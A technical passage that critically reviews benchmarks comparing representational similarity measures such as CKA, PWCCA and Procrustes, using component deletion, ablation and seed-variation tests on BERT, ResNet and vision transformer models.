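The best representation is a useful reference because poor representations can be poor in different ways. Two layers might both have a probe accuracy of 60 percent but lead to errors on different inputs. Their accuracy gap is zero, but a good measure should put them far apart. If one of them were the reference, the test would penalize the measure for doing so. Ding and colleagues argue that a drop in accuracy from the best representation is more likely to come with a larger difference between representations. Using the best representation also makes the gap unambiguous, because a gap of 0.10 must then mean lower accuracy, while a gap from a mid-ranked reference could mean higher or lower accuracy.

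Because this procedure measures every distance from one reference representation, an unusual reference affects all the distances. In a set of 120 representations, it uses only 119 of the 7,140 possible distances. The ReSi benchmark avoids this problem by computing the similarity of all 45 pairs among ten models and correlating these values with the target quantity, as *From Layers to Networks* describes. But this includes pairs of weak models that may fail in different ways, and the 45 values are not independent because each model appears in nine of them.

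### Why a perfect correlation is not expected

Ding and colleagues expect even a good measure to score well below 1 on any single benchmark, because the measure has to reflect every important difference between two representations, while the benchmark tests only one kind of function. They therefore look for a measure that scores consistently well across many functions.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports how often one representation achieves more than 95 percent of another's accuracy at each level of representational similarity. The proportion approaches 100 percent as similarity approaches 1, but it is often high at low similarity as well. A small distance should therefore imply a small accuracy gap, while a large distance may accompany a gap of any size. Rank correlation penalises a measure when a large distance accompanies a small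 gap, even if the distance is correct. In the worked example, $B_1$ might differ from the reference in information that this probe never used, so its distance can be called an error only relative to the chosen probe.

### Shared seeds and p-values

An ordinary p-value for a rank correlation assumes that the observations are independent, but the representations in these benchmarks usually are not. For example, the 120 representations in Ding and colleagues' layer-depth set for language come from only ten networks. The twelve layers of each network share its initial weights and training history, so if one network is unusual, all twelve of its layers may be too.

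With 120 independent observations, a Spearman correlation of about 0.18 is significant at the 5 percent level. With ten, it has to reach about 0.65. The effective number of observations in the set is somewhere between 10 and 120, but the exact number is unknown. Ding and colleagues report the ordinary p-values in an appendix, some as small as $10^{-46}$, but warn that they are invalid. They add that a correct calculation would tend to give larger values, so results that are already non-significant would stay that way. Results that now appear significant might no longer be significant under a correct calculation.

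They tested the differences between measures for the 100 fine-tuned BERT models, each with its own seed. They drew 100 models at random with replacement, used the most accurate model drawn as the reference, and computed each measure's rank correlation and the differences between these correlations. They repeated this 2,000 times and called a difference significant if the middle 95 percent of its values excluded zero. For the sets with shared seeds, one could resample whole networks, keeping each network's layers together, though ten networks would give only a rough answer.

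Balogh and Jelasity report ordinary p-values for sets of this kind and print "≈ 0" in place of any correlation that is not significant, which can hide a modest correlation. For example, their specificity test for convolutional networks on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, uses five networks of eight blocks each. With these 40 observations, a correlation of up to about 0.3 would not be significant.

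### One score for two virtues

Like the depth benchmark, the component-deletion benchmark also varies the seed. Ding and colleagues take one layer from each of ten BERT models at 14 levels of deletion, from no components removed to all but one, and repeat this for five layers. In both benchmarks the reference is the most accurate representation in the whole pool, so most of the others come from a different network.

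Balogh and Jelasity's sensitivity test seems to have the same structure, although they describe it as a series of approximations to one fixed layer. For the last block of their ImageNet networks, they report a Spearman correlation of 0.2606 with a p-value of 0.0294. These values are consistent with a sample of 70 representations, 14 ranks for each of five networks.

A strong response to the seed can lower a measure's sensitivity score. An intact layer from another network has nearly the same accuracy as the reference, but a measure that assigns it a large distance will rank it as less similar to the reference than damaged versions of the reference's own layer. In the depth benchmark, however, a measure must respond to depth to score well.

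A strong response to the seed may do little to lower the correlation on the depth set, although Ding and colleagues take a high correlation there as a sign of a weak response. Suppose a measure follows depth perfectly but, like the imaginary measure that failed the seed test earlier, adds a constant to every distance between two networks. Suppose the constant is so large that every layer of another network is further from the reference than any layer of the reference's own network. Assume also that accuracy depends only on depth and rises towards the last layer, which is the reference. The constant is the same for all 108 representations from other networks, so it doesn't change their order. It can only disturb comparisons between one of those and one of the 11 remaining layers of the reference's network. The table gives the count, treating pairs of equal accuracy as correct, and the same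 calculation for deletion with an intact layer as the reference.

| | Depth set | Deletion set |
|---|---|---|
| Representations besides the reference | 119 | 139 |
| From the reference's own network | 11 | 13 |
| Pairs to put in order | 7,021 | 9,591 |
| Pairs with one member from the reference's network | 1,188 | 1,638 |
| Pairs in the wrong order | 594 | 819 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.83 | 0.83 |

A real measure's response to the seed varies across networks and layers rather than adding a constant, so it also disrupts the ordering of the other pairs and lowers the score further. Still, most of the pairs in both sets test whether a measure tracks depth or deletion among networks that all differ from the reference in seed. To score sensitivity and specificity separately, one could compute tau within the reference's own network and also report how often the measure correctly orders a representation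 from that network against one from another.

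## Sensitivity tests: degrading one layer step by step

In 2021, Ding and colleagues ran a sensitivity test on BERT in which they deleted one layer's principal components, starting with the smallest, and CKA did badly. Balogh and Jelasity later repeated the test on vision models, with more mixed results.

### How component deletion works

Singular value decomposition writes a centred representation as $X=U\Sigma V^\top$. Each column of *V* is a principal component, and the square of the matching singular value is proportional to the variance of the activations along it. To delete the *k* smallest components, we keep the first *p* − *k* columns of *V* and project the activations onto them:

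$$\hat X_{-k}=X\,V_{p-k}$$

Each input now has *p* − *k* coordinates instead of *p*, which is no obstacle to comparing the reduced layer with the original.

Suppose a layer has four components that account for 70, 20, 7 and 3 percent of the variance. Deleting the smallest leaves 97 percent of the variance, so the cloud of points hardly changes shape. But if the fourth component is the only one that separates positive from negative film reviews, the accuracy of a sentiment probe drops to chance at the first step. If sentiment lies along the first component instead, accuracy doesn't fall until the last step. The test should therefore measure probe accuracy as well as the number of deleted components.

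Deleting the smallest components first is the hardest order for measures like CKA that give most weight to high-variance directions. If Ding and colleagues had deleted the largest component first, the CKA score would have changed immediately. Failing this test shows that a measure is insensitive to low-variance directions, but is much weaker evidence about its sensitivity to other kinds of damage.

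CCA can detect a deletion only if we average over all the original layer's directions and count the missing ones as zero. Every direction in the reduced layer also exists in the original, so all the correlations between the two equal 1, and averaging over those alone would give a distance of zero however much we deleted. When we include the missing directions, the distance based on the plain mean equals the fraction of components deleted, whatever their variance.

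### The result on BERT

Ding and colleagues applied the test to the last layer of BERT base, which has 768 neurons. Their probe classified the sentiment of sentences from film reviews and was 80 percent accurate on the intact layer, compared with 50 percent by chance. The table shows where each measure's distance passed the seed threshold described earlier.

| Measure | Components deleted at detection | Components left | Probe accuracy at that point |
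|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | about 346 | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | about 115 | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | about 23 | 63% |

CKA did not detect the degradation until the layer's accuracy, initially 30 percentage points above chance, had fallen by 17 points. Procrustes detected it after a drop of 10 points, and PWCCA after a drop of 5.

PWCCA did this even though its threshold was the hardest to cross, because it puts networks with different seeds far apart. CKA puts them close together, so its threshold was low, but CKA crossed it only after almost every component was removed. Klabunde and colleagues cite the result in their survey as a sign that CKA is much less sensitive to component removal than the other two measures.

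The benchmark version pools ten BERT networks and uses 14 unevenly spaced levels of deletion. The first six steps remove 100 components each, and the remaining seven cover the last 168, which account for most of the variance. Averaged over layers 8 to 12, Spearman's rho between distance and loss of probe accuracy was 0.870 for PWCCA, 0.860 for Procrustes and 0.751 for CKA.

Within a single network, CKA and Procrustes would rarely get the order wrong, because each further deletion moves a layer further from its intact version under both measures. The errors arise when the pool includes layers from different networks. Under CKA, the last layer with 90 percent of its components deleted is still closer to its intact version than the last layer of a network trained from another seed is on average, even though the other network's layer has lost no accuracy. Deleting components can also bring a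 layer closer to a reference layer in another network, if the two networks did not share those components.

How far CKA falls behind PWCCA depends on the layer. In layer 12, which Ding and colleagues used for the threshold test, CKA's rho was 0.766 and PWCCA's was 0.955. In layer 10, CKA's was 0.818 and PWCCA's was 0.874. The 97 percent figure therefore comes from the layer where CKA compares worst with PWCCA, and quoting it as typical of BERT would be a mistake.

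The unweighted versions of CCA, based on the mean correlation and the mean squared correlation, both averaged about 0.75 over the five layers, the same as CKA, so the benchmark also does not show that CCA is sensitive in general. They register every deletion in proportion to its size, but they also respond to all the small directions in which two seeds differ, which lowers their scores in the pooled ranking. PWCCA's weights presumably remove enough of this noise to leave the effect of the deletion visible.

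In their image experiments, Ding and colleagues varied only layer depth and seed, and they ran no deletion test on vision models. Their evidence that CKA is insensitive to small components therefore comes from one family of language models and one sentiment probe.

### The same test on vision models

Balogh and Jelasity used two kinds of image classifier. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network built from eight residual blocks, each a group of layers whose input is added to its output. ViT-Ti is a small vision transformer with twelve blocks. It cuts the image into square patches, treats each patch as a token with 192 activations, and adds an extra class token, which it uses to classify the image.

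They trained both architectures on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and ImageNet. Within each setting, the networks differed only in their random seed.

| | ResNet-18 | ViT-Ti |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds on CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 10 each | 10 each |
| Seeds on ImageNet | 5 | 5 |
| Blocks tested | 5 to 8 | 7 to 12 (9 to 12 on ImageNet) |
| Ranks | Blocks 5 and 6: 13 ranks from 256 to 1. Blocks 7 and 8: 14 ranks from 512 to 1 | 16 ranks from 192 to 1 |
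| What the linear probe reads | Each channel's average over the image | The class token |
| Mean accuracy on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet | 93.6%, 95.9%, 69.3% | 88.9%, 90.1%, 65.5% |

The rank is the number of components left, so the highest rank in each list is the intact layer. The ranks fall in equal steps at first and then halve, which gives the test smaller steps at low ranks, where each remaining component carries more variance.

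Balogh and Jelasity trained 3,590 linear probes, one for each combination of network, block and rank. Each block gives a benchmark of 130 to 160 representations on the two small datasets and 65 to 80 on ImageNet. They scored each benchmark using Ding and colleagues' procedure and averaged the results over blocks. The averages for Kendall's tau were as follows.

| Dataset and network | CKA | PWCCA | Procrustes |
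|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.569 | 0.628 | 0.548 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-Ti | 0.485 | 0.826 | 0.732 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 0.692 | 0.691 | 0.574 |
| SVHN, ViT-Ti | 0.704 | 0.618 | 0.697 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.776 | 0.832 | 0.670 |
| ImageNet, ViT-Ti | 0.595 | 0.836 | 0.642 |

### Is CKA insensitive on vision models?

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that CKA performs poorly in the sensitivity test, in agreement with Ding and colleagues, and that Procrustes is inconsistent. The first conclusion is too strong for these results. CKA has the lowest tau in only two of the six settings, both with transformers. Its worst result, 0.485 on the CIFAR-10 transformers, is clearly poor compared with PWCCA's 0.826. But CKA beats Procrustes in four settings, and both average 0.64 across all six, compared with 0.74 for PWCCA.

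CKA beats Procrustes by more than 0.1 on the SVHN and ImageNet ResNets, but by only 0.02 on the CIFAR-10 ResNets and 0.007 on the SVHN transformers. If we use Spearman's rho, Procrustes leads on the transformers, 0.846 to 0.838. With five or ten independent networks per setting, differences this small are weak evidence that either measure is better.

Two sets of values in the block-by-block results also look like copying errors. For the CIFAR-10 ResNets, PWCCA and Procrustes each have the same scores and p-values in blocks 7 and 8. If the true Procrustes score in one of those blocks were 0.09 higher, Procrustes would overtake CKA in that setting. For the SVHN ResNets, all three measures have the same scores and p-values in block 5 as in the specificity test on CIFAR-10 transformers. Without that block, the SVHN averages are 0.684 for CKA, 0.705 for PWCCA and 0.588 for Procrustes, so CKA still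 beats Procrustes comfortably but no longer ties with PWCCA.

These correlations can't confirm or refute the 97 percent result because they don't involve a threshold. A measure could order the damaged layers quite well even if most of its distances for them were smaller than its distance between seeds. Testing the BERT finding on vision models would require reporting the rank at which each measure's distance first exceeds its distance between seeds, and the probe accuracy at that rank.

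Small components may also matter less in this experiment. Ding and colleagues probed BERT networks that had learned only to model language, so their training had not pushed sentiment into the largest components. Balogh and Jelasity instead probed classifiers for the classes they had been trained to recognise. The late layers of a classifier tend to gather each class's images into a cluster, and the centres of ten clusters span at most nine dimensions once the data are centred. If those dimensions dominate the variance, a late layer of a CIFAR-10 network could lose hundreds of components with little loss of accuracy. A small CKA distance would then be correct for most of the deletions, and their ranking by probe accuracy would mostly reflect noise in the probes.

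### Variation between blocks

Tau varies widely between blocks, particularly for CKA, and the averages don't show this. The table gives tau for the six transformer blocks that Balogh and Jelasity tested on the two smaller datasets.

| Block | CIFAR-10: CKA | CIFAR-10: PWCCA | CIFAR-10: Procrustes | SVHN: CKA | SVHN: PWCCA | SVHN: Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.571 | 0.833 | 0.711 | 0.540 | 0.643 | 0.556 |
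| 8 | 0.460 | 0.840 | 0.717 | 0.635 | 0.644 | 0.660 |
| 9 | 0.555 | 0.838 | 0.776 | 0.685 | 0.638 | 0.720 |
| 10 | 0.540 | 0.849 | 0.786 | 0.785 | 0.615 | 0.764 |
| 11 | 0.495 | 0.833 | 0.758 | 0.772 | 0.593 | 0.731 |
| 12 | 0.290 | 0.764 | 0.646 | 0.806 | 0.575 | 0.749 |

CKA starts at about the same level on both datasets. By block 12 it has fallen to 0.290 on CIFAR-10, by far the worst of the three, and risen to 0.806 on SVHN, the best of the three. The architecture, ranks and number of seeds are the same, but the networks differ in more than their images. Balogh and Jelasity trained the CIFAR-10 transformers for 400 epochs on synthetic images that imitate CIFAR-10, and the SVHN transformers for 100 epochs on real photographs. The SVHN networks also vary more in accuracy from seed to seed, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the CIFAR-10 networks.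 Any of these differences could contribute to the reversal.

On the ResNets, CKA scores lowest in the last block on every dataset (0.427 on CIFAR-10, 0.549 on SVHN and 0.622 on ImageNet). The clustering of classes might explain the first two scores. It is less convincing for ImageNet, where there are a thousand classes and the block has only 512 channels. PWCCA and Procrustes also have their lowest ImageNet scores in that block, so the problem is not specific to CKA.

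The six-setting summary averages over blocks, which obscures a difference between architectures. CKA beats Procrustes in 14 of the 28 blocks, made up of 10 of the 12 ResNet blocks but only 4 of the 16 transformer blocks. The vision results are therefore compatible with the original finding on BERT, which is also a transformer, but they do not support extending it to convolutional networks.

### Different preprocessing for different measures

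The difference between architectures may come more from the matrices used to compute CKA than from its formula. Balogh and Jelasity flattened each image's activations into one row before computing CKA, but treated every position or token as a separate sample for PWCCA and Procrustes. They took the code for CKA from Kornblith and colleagues and the code for the other two from Ding and colleagues.

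A CIFAR-10 image gives their transformer 64 patches and a class token, 65 tokens in all. For the 10,000 test images, the two treatments produce these matrices:

| | CKA | PWCCA and Procrustes |
|---|---|---|
| One row for each | image | token |
| Rows | 10,000 | 650,000 |
| Columns | 12,480 | 192 |

When a matrix has more columns than rows, CKA is prone to the upward bias discussed earlier, as *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) also notes. By the earlier estimate, unrelated layers would score about 0.56 by chance with the flattened matrix (less for real activations) and close to zero with the token matrix. Deletion lowers the rank, which shrinks the bias and so pushes CKA's distances up as the damage grows. The bias may therefore have helped CKA in this test, so we cannot assume that removing it would raise CKA's scores.

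Centring also has a different effect in the two cases. When each image is a row, subtracting the column means removes the average activation at every position separately. When each token is a row, there is only one mean per neuron, so any difference between positions that is the same in every image stays in the data. A vision transformer adds a position signal to its patches, and this shared pattern could make up a good part of the variance that PWCCA and Procrustes compare, although it does not distinguish one image from another.

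Neither treatment gives the distance measures the same input as the probe. In the transformers, the probe uses only the class token, which supplies one of every 65 rows for PWCCA and Procrustes and 192 of the 12,480 columns for CKA. A change in the patch tokens can therefore alter all three distances without affecting the probe. In the ResNets, the probe uses channel averages, which don't record where in the image a feature occurred, whereas flattened CKA compares the activations position by position.

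The confound affects every comparison between CKA and the other two measures, including CKA's wins over Procrustes on the ResNets. It does not affect the comparison between PWCCA and Procrustes, which used identical matrices. That comparison gives the most reliable ranking in the vision test, with PWCCA having the higher tau in five of the six settings (all but the SVHN transformers). PWCCA was also slightly ahead on BERT.

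The confound would be easy to remove by computing CKA from the token matrix. Linear CKA uses only the products $X^\top X$, $Y^\top Y$ and $Y^\top X$, which are 192 by 192 here however many rows there are. In the BERT test, Ding and colleagues computed all the measures from the same centred and normalised matrices, so this confound can't explain CKA's poor result there.

### Switching off units instead of components

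Principal components are directions computed from the activations, and damage to a network seldom removes exactly the smallest of them. In *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024) instead damaged layers by ablation, switching off groups of units so that their activations no longer reached the next layer. They then tested whether similarity measures track the resulting change in function.

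Their design uses two standards of function. The first is linear decodability, measured by probe accuracy. The second is the network's own performance when its later layers receive the damaged activations.

Damaging a layer can affect decodability and the network's own accuracy very differently. Suppose two groups of units, A and B, both indicate whether a picture contains an animal, but the later layers use only A. If we switch off A, a linear classifier fitted to the damaged layer can still detect animals from B, so decodability hardly falls, but the network's accuracy collapses. If a third group, C, encodes the background colour and the later layers ignore it, switching off C prevents a decoder from recovering the colour but doesn't change the network's accuracy.

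On average, Procrustes and CKA tracked function better than CCA-based measures regularised with a penalty that damps low-variance directions. This reverses part of the ranking from component deletion, where PWCCA came first on BERT and in four of the six vision settings. CKA was also among the more sensitive measures in this test, although it was supposed to lack sensitivity.

The kind of damage probably explains much of the change. Each unit usually contributes to many principal components, including large ones, so switching off a group of units alters the high-variance directions that dominate CKA. Deleting components from smallest to largest leaves those directions intact until the end. The CCA variants also differ. Regularisation reduces the influence of low-variance directions, and responding to those directions helped PWCCA detect deletions early. Hayne and colleagues' result is therefore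 consistent with the finding on BERT, but it shows that a ranking of measures by sensitivity holds only for a particular kind of damage.

All the measures that Hayne and colleagues tested were more sensitive to changes in decodability than to changes in network performance, and the advantage of Procrustes and CKA was smaller when the measures were judged against performance. This fits the proof by Harvey and colleagues that CKA and mean squared CCA both measure the average agreement between linear readouts. Such a score depends on what the representation contains and does not use the weights of the later layers.

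Ding and colleagues and Balogh and Jelasity both used the more favourable standard in their component-deletion studies. They measured accuracy with probes fitted to the reduced representations, so each probe could adapt to the remaining components. The network's own later layers could not have adapted this way. If they had received the reduced layer as input, accuracy might have fallen further, or by the same amount after fewer deletions. The number of components deleted before a measure detects the damage would then correspond to a different loss of function.

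## Specificity tests: same architecture, different random seed

Changing the seed usually has little effect on what a layer can do, so a good measure should match a layer to its counterpart in a network that differs only in its seed. Kornblith and colleagues made this a simple test in 2019, and Balogh and Jelasity later repeated it on other vision models, calling it "layer identification".

### Finding the corresponding layer

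The test uses two networks with the same architecture but different random seeds. For each layer of the first network, we compute its similarity to every layer of the second and pick the most similar one. The pick is correct if the two layers are at the same position in their networks. The score is the percentage of correct picks over all layers and all pairs of networks.

| Networks | Chance | CKA | PWCCA | Procrustes |
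|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-layer convolutional networks, CIFAR-10 (Kornblith and colleagues) | 11.1% | 99.3% | 11.1% | not tested |
| Transformers for translation (Kornblith and colleagues) | 8.3% | 73.6–95.6% | 87.0–96.1% | not tested |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 (Balogh and Jelasity) | 12.5% | 96.1% | 12.5% | 19.2% |
| ViT-Ti, CIFAR-10 (Balogh and Jelasity) | 8.3% | 34.8% | 8.3% | 18.3% |

Each row comes from ten networks. The translation models have ranges because Kornblith and colleagues recorded activations at four points within each of the 12 sublayers.

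CKA matched layers almost perfectly on both kinds of convolutional network, while PWCCA did no better than chance. The other CCA variants also did badly on the ten-layer networks. SVCCA reached at most 15.1 percent accuracy and did not recover the order of the layers, however many components were kept. The plain mean of the CCA correlations scored 1.4 percent, far below chance, so it must have consistently matched layers to particular wrong ones.

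In the less well-known results for the translation models, every measure passed, and PWCCA beat linear CKA at three of the four recording points. The usual summary, that CKA finds corresponding layers and CCA does not, is therefore false for one of the two architectures in the paper that introduced the test.

CKA's score on those models also depends heavily on where activations are recorded. Two of the four recording points lie just before and just after a step that multiplies each neuron's activation by its own constant. This step adds no information, and CCA is unaffected by it, so the mean CCA score is 85.3 percent at both points. CKA's score, however, rises from 78.6 percent before the step to 95.6 percent after it. Its success at matching layers therefore depends partly on how strongly the network scales each neuron.

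### Why PWCCA scores exactly at chance

PWCCA's scores in its three failures are suspiciously close to the average for random guessing. Ten ResNets with eight blocks each give 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 picks, and PWCCA's 12.5 percent accuracy means 90 were correct. The transformers give 1,080 picks and the ten-layer networks 810 (nine layers each, without the output layer), and PWCCA's percentages again correspond to 90 correct picks. Random guessing would average 90 correct picks in each experiment, but would produce exactly 90 only about one time in 22. If we treat the guesses as independent, the chance of exactly 90 in all three experiments is about one in 10,000.

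A measure that always picked the same layer would score exactly 90, because it would be right once for each of the 90 ordered pairs of networks, when that layer was the correct match. This is the simplest explanation of the three scores, and it means that PWCCA was giving the same answer whatever layer it had to match, rather than confusing neighbouring layers.

For the ten-layer networks, differences in width could produce such a favourite. Projecting a random direction in *n*-dimensional space onto a *p*-dimensional subspace preserves *p*/*n* of its squared length on average. Two unrelated layers therefore have a mean squared CCA correlation of about *p*/*n*, where *n* is the number of examples and *p* is the width of the wider layer. Kornblith and colleagues used the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and the first layers of their network have 16,384 activations per image. Such a layer would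 score about 0.33 by chance against any narrower layer, while a layer with 4,096 activations would score at most 0.08 against a layer narrower than itself. The sublayers of the translation models all have the same width, so none of them has this advantage, and PWCCA did well on those models.

Width matters less for the ResNets, because Balogh and Jelasity treated positions as samples, but their procedure may have introduced a different bias. ResNet-18 has eight blocks, in four pairs with different grid sizes. In their rank-correlation tests, Balogh and Jelasity averaged each channel over the whole image whenever two blocks had different grids. If they did the same here, they compared the correct block position by position but six of its seven competitors only on channel averages. Averages may well be easier to match, which would disadvantage PWCCA and Procrustes but not CKA, for which they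 flattened every layer.

Neither explanation works for the vision transformers, whose blocks all have the same width and the same number of tokens. A possible cause is the position signal, a pattern that depends only on a token's position. PWCCA can match this pattern almost perfectly even if each network stores it in different directions. If one block carries more of it than the others, that block could be the best match for all of them. Listing the best matches under PWCCA would be enough to check this.

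### Are the layers of a vision transformer too alike to tell apart?

CKA's drop from 96.1 percent on ResNets to 34.8 percent on vision transformers could mean that CKA is worse at comparing transformers, or that neighbouring transformer blocks really are alike. Balogh and Jelasity lean towards the second explanation. They note that all the methods have difficulty with this architecture, and connect this with earlier work on how vision transformers differ from convolutional networks.

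CKA's score fits that view. A measure that always narrowed the choice to the correct block and its immediate neighbours, then picked one of them at random, would be right a third of the time for the ten inner blocks and half the time for the first and last, or 36 percent overall. CKA's 34.8 percent is close to this, although other patterns of error could produce the same figure.

Near misses of this kind would hardly count against a measure. Each transformer block adds its output to its input, so two neighbouring blocks can share most of their content. If a linear probe is equally accurate on both, a measure that puts them at almost the same distance is correct, but the identification test still penalises it. The test treats missing by one block as just as wrong as missing by ten. Reporting how many blocks the picks missed by on average, along with the difference in probe accuracy, would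 separate harmless errors from serious ones.

However, similarity between layers cannot explain the errors of all three measures. If the blocks were just hard to tell apart, PWCCA's errors should also have clustered around the correct block, and its score would have been well above 8.3 percent. Procrustes did about twice as well as chance, which is too low if its errors were typically off by one block, but might be consistent with errors of two or three blocks. The ViT results are therefore good evidence that PWCCA failed, at least with this preprocessing, and weak evidence that CKA did.

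All three measures scored 100 percent when Balogh and Jelasity used them to find a layer within its own network. This test is very easy to pass, because each measure gives identical representations the best possible score.

### A change of seed against a change of depth

Layer identification compares a layer only with layers of the other network. The BERT test described earlier, which PWCCA failed and CKA passed, also compared a layer with the other layers of its own network, so that the effect of the seed could be compared with the effect of depth.

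Procrustes fell between the other two measures. Ding and colleagues found that it could distinguish a change of seed from a change of depth once the layers were four or five apart, while CKA could do so at about three. Procrustes is therefore better described as moderately specific on this test than as passing or failing it.

PWCCA's failure on BERT is consistent with its success on the translation models, even though both are text Transformers with layers of equal width. A measure can respond strongly to the seed and still find the corresponding layer, as in the earlier example where a constant was added to every distance between networks.

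The distance a measure finds between seeds also depends on the networks being compared. Kornblith and colleagues found that wider networks trained from different seeds have more similar representations under CKA, with scores approaching 1 as width grows, and that early layers approach 1 at smaller widths than late layers. A measure could therefore look specific on wide networks but not on narrow ones, so a comparison of two measures' specificity is fair only if both are tested on the same networks.

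The rank correlations for BERT put the measures in the same order as the simple test does, but the differences are much smaller. For the 120 layers from ten networks, with a sentiment probe, Ding and colleagues report a Spearman's rho of 0.905 for CKA, 0.890 for Procrustes and 0.829 for PWCCA. A measure can evidently fail the simple test completely and still have a high correlation, as the earlier calculation for this set suggested.

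The unweighted CCA scores support this point. The plain mean of the correlations had a rho of 0.857 with the sentiment probe and 0.849 with the question-answering probe, better than PWCCA on both and close to Procrustes on the second. Yet CCA without weights gives the small, noisy directions more influence than PWCCA does, so one would expect it to respond even more strongly to the seed. (The p-values printed beside these figures are all 1, which suggests a reversed sign somewhere in the calculation, so they deserve some caution.)

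### Rank correlations on vision models

Ding and colleagues ran the same benchmark on ResNet-14, a small convolutional network. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with different seeds and took all 14 layers of each, which gave 70 representations. The probes classified images from CIFAR-100 and house numbers from SVHN.

| Probe | CKA, rho | Procrustes, rho | CKA, tau | Procrustes, tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
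| CIFAR-100 | 0.507 | 0.485 | 0.359 | 0.376 |
| SVHN | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.255 | 0.272 |

CKA is slightly ahead by Spearman's rho and Procrustes by Kendall's tau. With only five independent networks, we can't conclude from these differences which measure is better.

Both measures do much worse here than on BERT, where their rho was close to 0.9. The probe task may be part of the reason. The networks had learned to classify CIFAR-10, so their last layers may have discarded information useful for reading house numbers. Probe accuracy would then peak somewhere in the middle of the network. A layer just before the peak and a much later one could have the same accuracy gap but very different distances from the reference, and a measure that followed depth correctly would score lower. The layers also had more activations than there were images, which inflates CKA by an amount that depends on the layer's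 width.

Balogh and Jelasity avoided the first problem by probing each network for the classes it was trained on. Their specificity test used every block of the ResNets and vision transformers from their sensitivity test, with 40 to 120 representations in each setting. Kendall's tau was as follows.

| Dataset and network | CKA | PWCCA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.859 | 0.729 | 0.768 |
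| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 0.929 | 0.761 | 0.927 |
| SVHN, ViT-Ti | 0.715 | 0.302 | −0.051 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.844 | 0.659 | 0.597 |
| ImageNet, ViT-Ti | 0.714 | 0.451 | 0.499 |

The table omits the sixth setting, CIFAR-10 with ViT-Ti, whose scores also appear in the sensitivity results for the SVHN ResNets. The copying error is probably in the sensitivity results, because a tau of 0.7189 with the printed p-value of $2.56\times10^{-31}$ requires 120 representations. This test had 120 (ten networks of 12 blocks), while the sensitivity test had 130. No conclusion here depends on the duplicated row.

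CKA has the highest tau in all five remaining settings, averaging 0.81, compared with 0.58 for PWCCA and 0.55 for Procrustes. Procrustes nearly equals CKA on the SVHN ResNets, but on the SVHN transformers its correlation is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.41). Balogh and Jelasity conclude that this inconsistency casts doubt on Ding and colleagues' recommendation to use Procrustes as a baseline.

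A strong response to the seed cannot by itself explain a tau of zero. Like the BERT set, the SVHN transformer set has 120 representations from ten networks. As calculated earlier, a measure that tracked depth perfectly but added a huge constant for every change of seed would still score 0.83 on such a set. To reach zero, Procrustes must also have failed to order the blocks of the other nine networks. This could happen if it put all those blocks at about the same distance from the reference, so that small random differences decided their order.

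The preprocessing difference described earlier may explain that, because position patterns shared by all images stayed in the token matrices used for PWCCA and Procrustes but not in the matrices used for CKA. Balogh and Jelasity also tested the error of a direct linear fit between two layers, also computed token by token. On the SVHN transformers, its tau was 0.290, close to PWCCA's 0.302. So the three measures computed on separate tokens did badly there, while CKA, computed on whole images, did well. On the ImageNet transformers, the same three scored between 0.45 and 0.50, compared with 0.71 for CKA.

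Given this pattern, the transformer results cannot establish CKA's advantage over Procrustes, although the pattern doesn't prove that the preprocessing caused the gap. The BERT results are better evidence for CKA's specificity because Ding and colleagues computed every measure from the same matrices. There, CKA led Procrustes in rank correlation by only about 0.015.

### Tests run by a measure's own authors

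Kornblith and colleagues introduced layer identification in the same paper that proposed CKA for comparing networks. They had an obvious interest in a test that CKA passed, and made it their main evidence that CKA was better than CCA. Balogh and Jelasity's replication on ResNet-18 is valuable because they recommend a measure based on stitching, not CKA. CKA still identified more layers correctly than any other method they tried.

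*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) proposes a version of CKA that corrects for similarities already present in the inputs. The paper compares every layer of one network with every layer of another that had a different initialisation, and averages the results over five models. Under both the corrected measure and ordinary CKA, each layer was most similar to the corresponding layer in the other network. No comparable replication supports this result.

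Averaging makes this version of the test easier to pass. Suppose that in five comparisons the correct layer scores 0.80 every time, while a neighbouring layer scores 0.82 in three and 0.60 in the other two. The neighbour's average is 0.73, so the averaged test records a correct match, whereas the original test would have recorded a success rate of 40 percent.

The result in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* shows that the correction preserved the specificity CKA already had, which is a reasonable thing to check for a new measure. It cannot show that the correction improves specificity, because ordinary CKA also passed. A harder test would use networks on which CKA fails, such as the vision transformers.

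### Changing CKA without changing what the network does

CKA's good results across random seeds don't carry over to all other harmless changes. According to Klabunde and colleagues, Davari and colleagues chose target CKA scores between several layers, then modified the representations to produce those scores while leaving functional similarity almost unchanged.

For example, suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated neurons, each with variance 1, and we record its activations on 10,000 inputs. A typical input's activations are then about 10 units from the mean. Suppose we move the activations for one input away from the rest, at right angles to that input's original activations, and compare the altered layer with the original. The network's accuracy on these inputs can change by at most 0.01 percentage points, because the activations for the other 9,999 are unchanged.

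| Distance moved | CKA distance (maximum 1) | Procrustes distance (maximum 2) | Mean CCA distance (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 units | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 units | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.009 |
| No limit | 0.999 | 1.98 | 0.010 |

CKA compares two tables of dot products, and the dot product of the moved input with itself grows with the square of the distance moved. At 1,000 units, that single entry outweighs the rest of the table, so the score mostly reflects one input. The CKA distance rises smoothly from 0 to 0.999 as the input moves, so we can produce any value in between by choosing how far to move it.

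A single input 100 times further out than the rest is an extreme case, but CKA also falls after much smaller shifts if they affect more inputs. If we move the activations for a random tenth of the inputs by 10 units, all in the same direction, CKA falls from 1 to 0.71. If we move them by 30 units, it falls to 0.12. When the next layer has fewer neurons than this one, it gives no weight to at least one direction, so activations can shift along that direction without changing the network's output.

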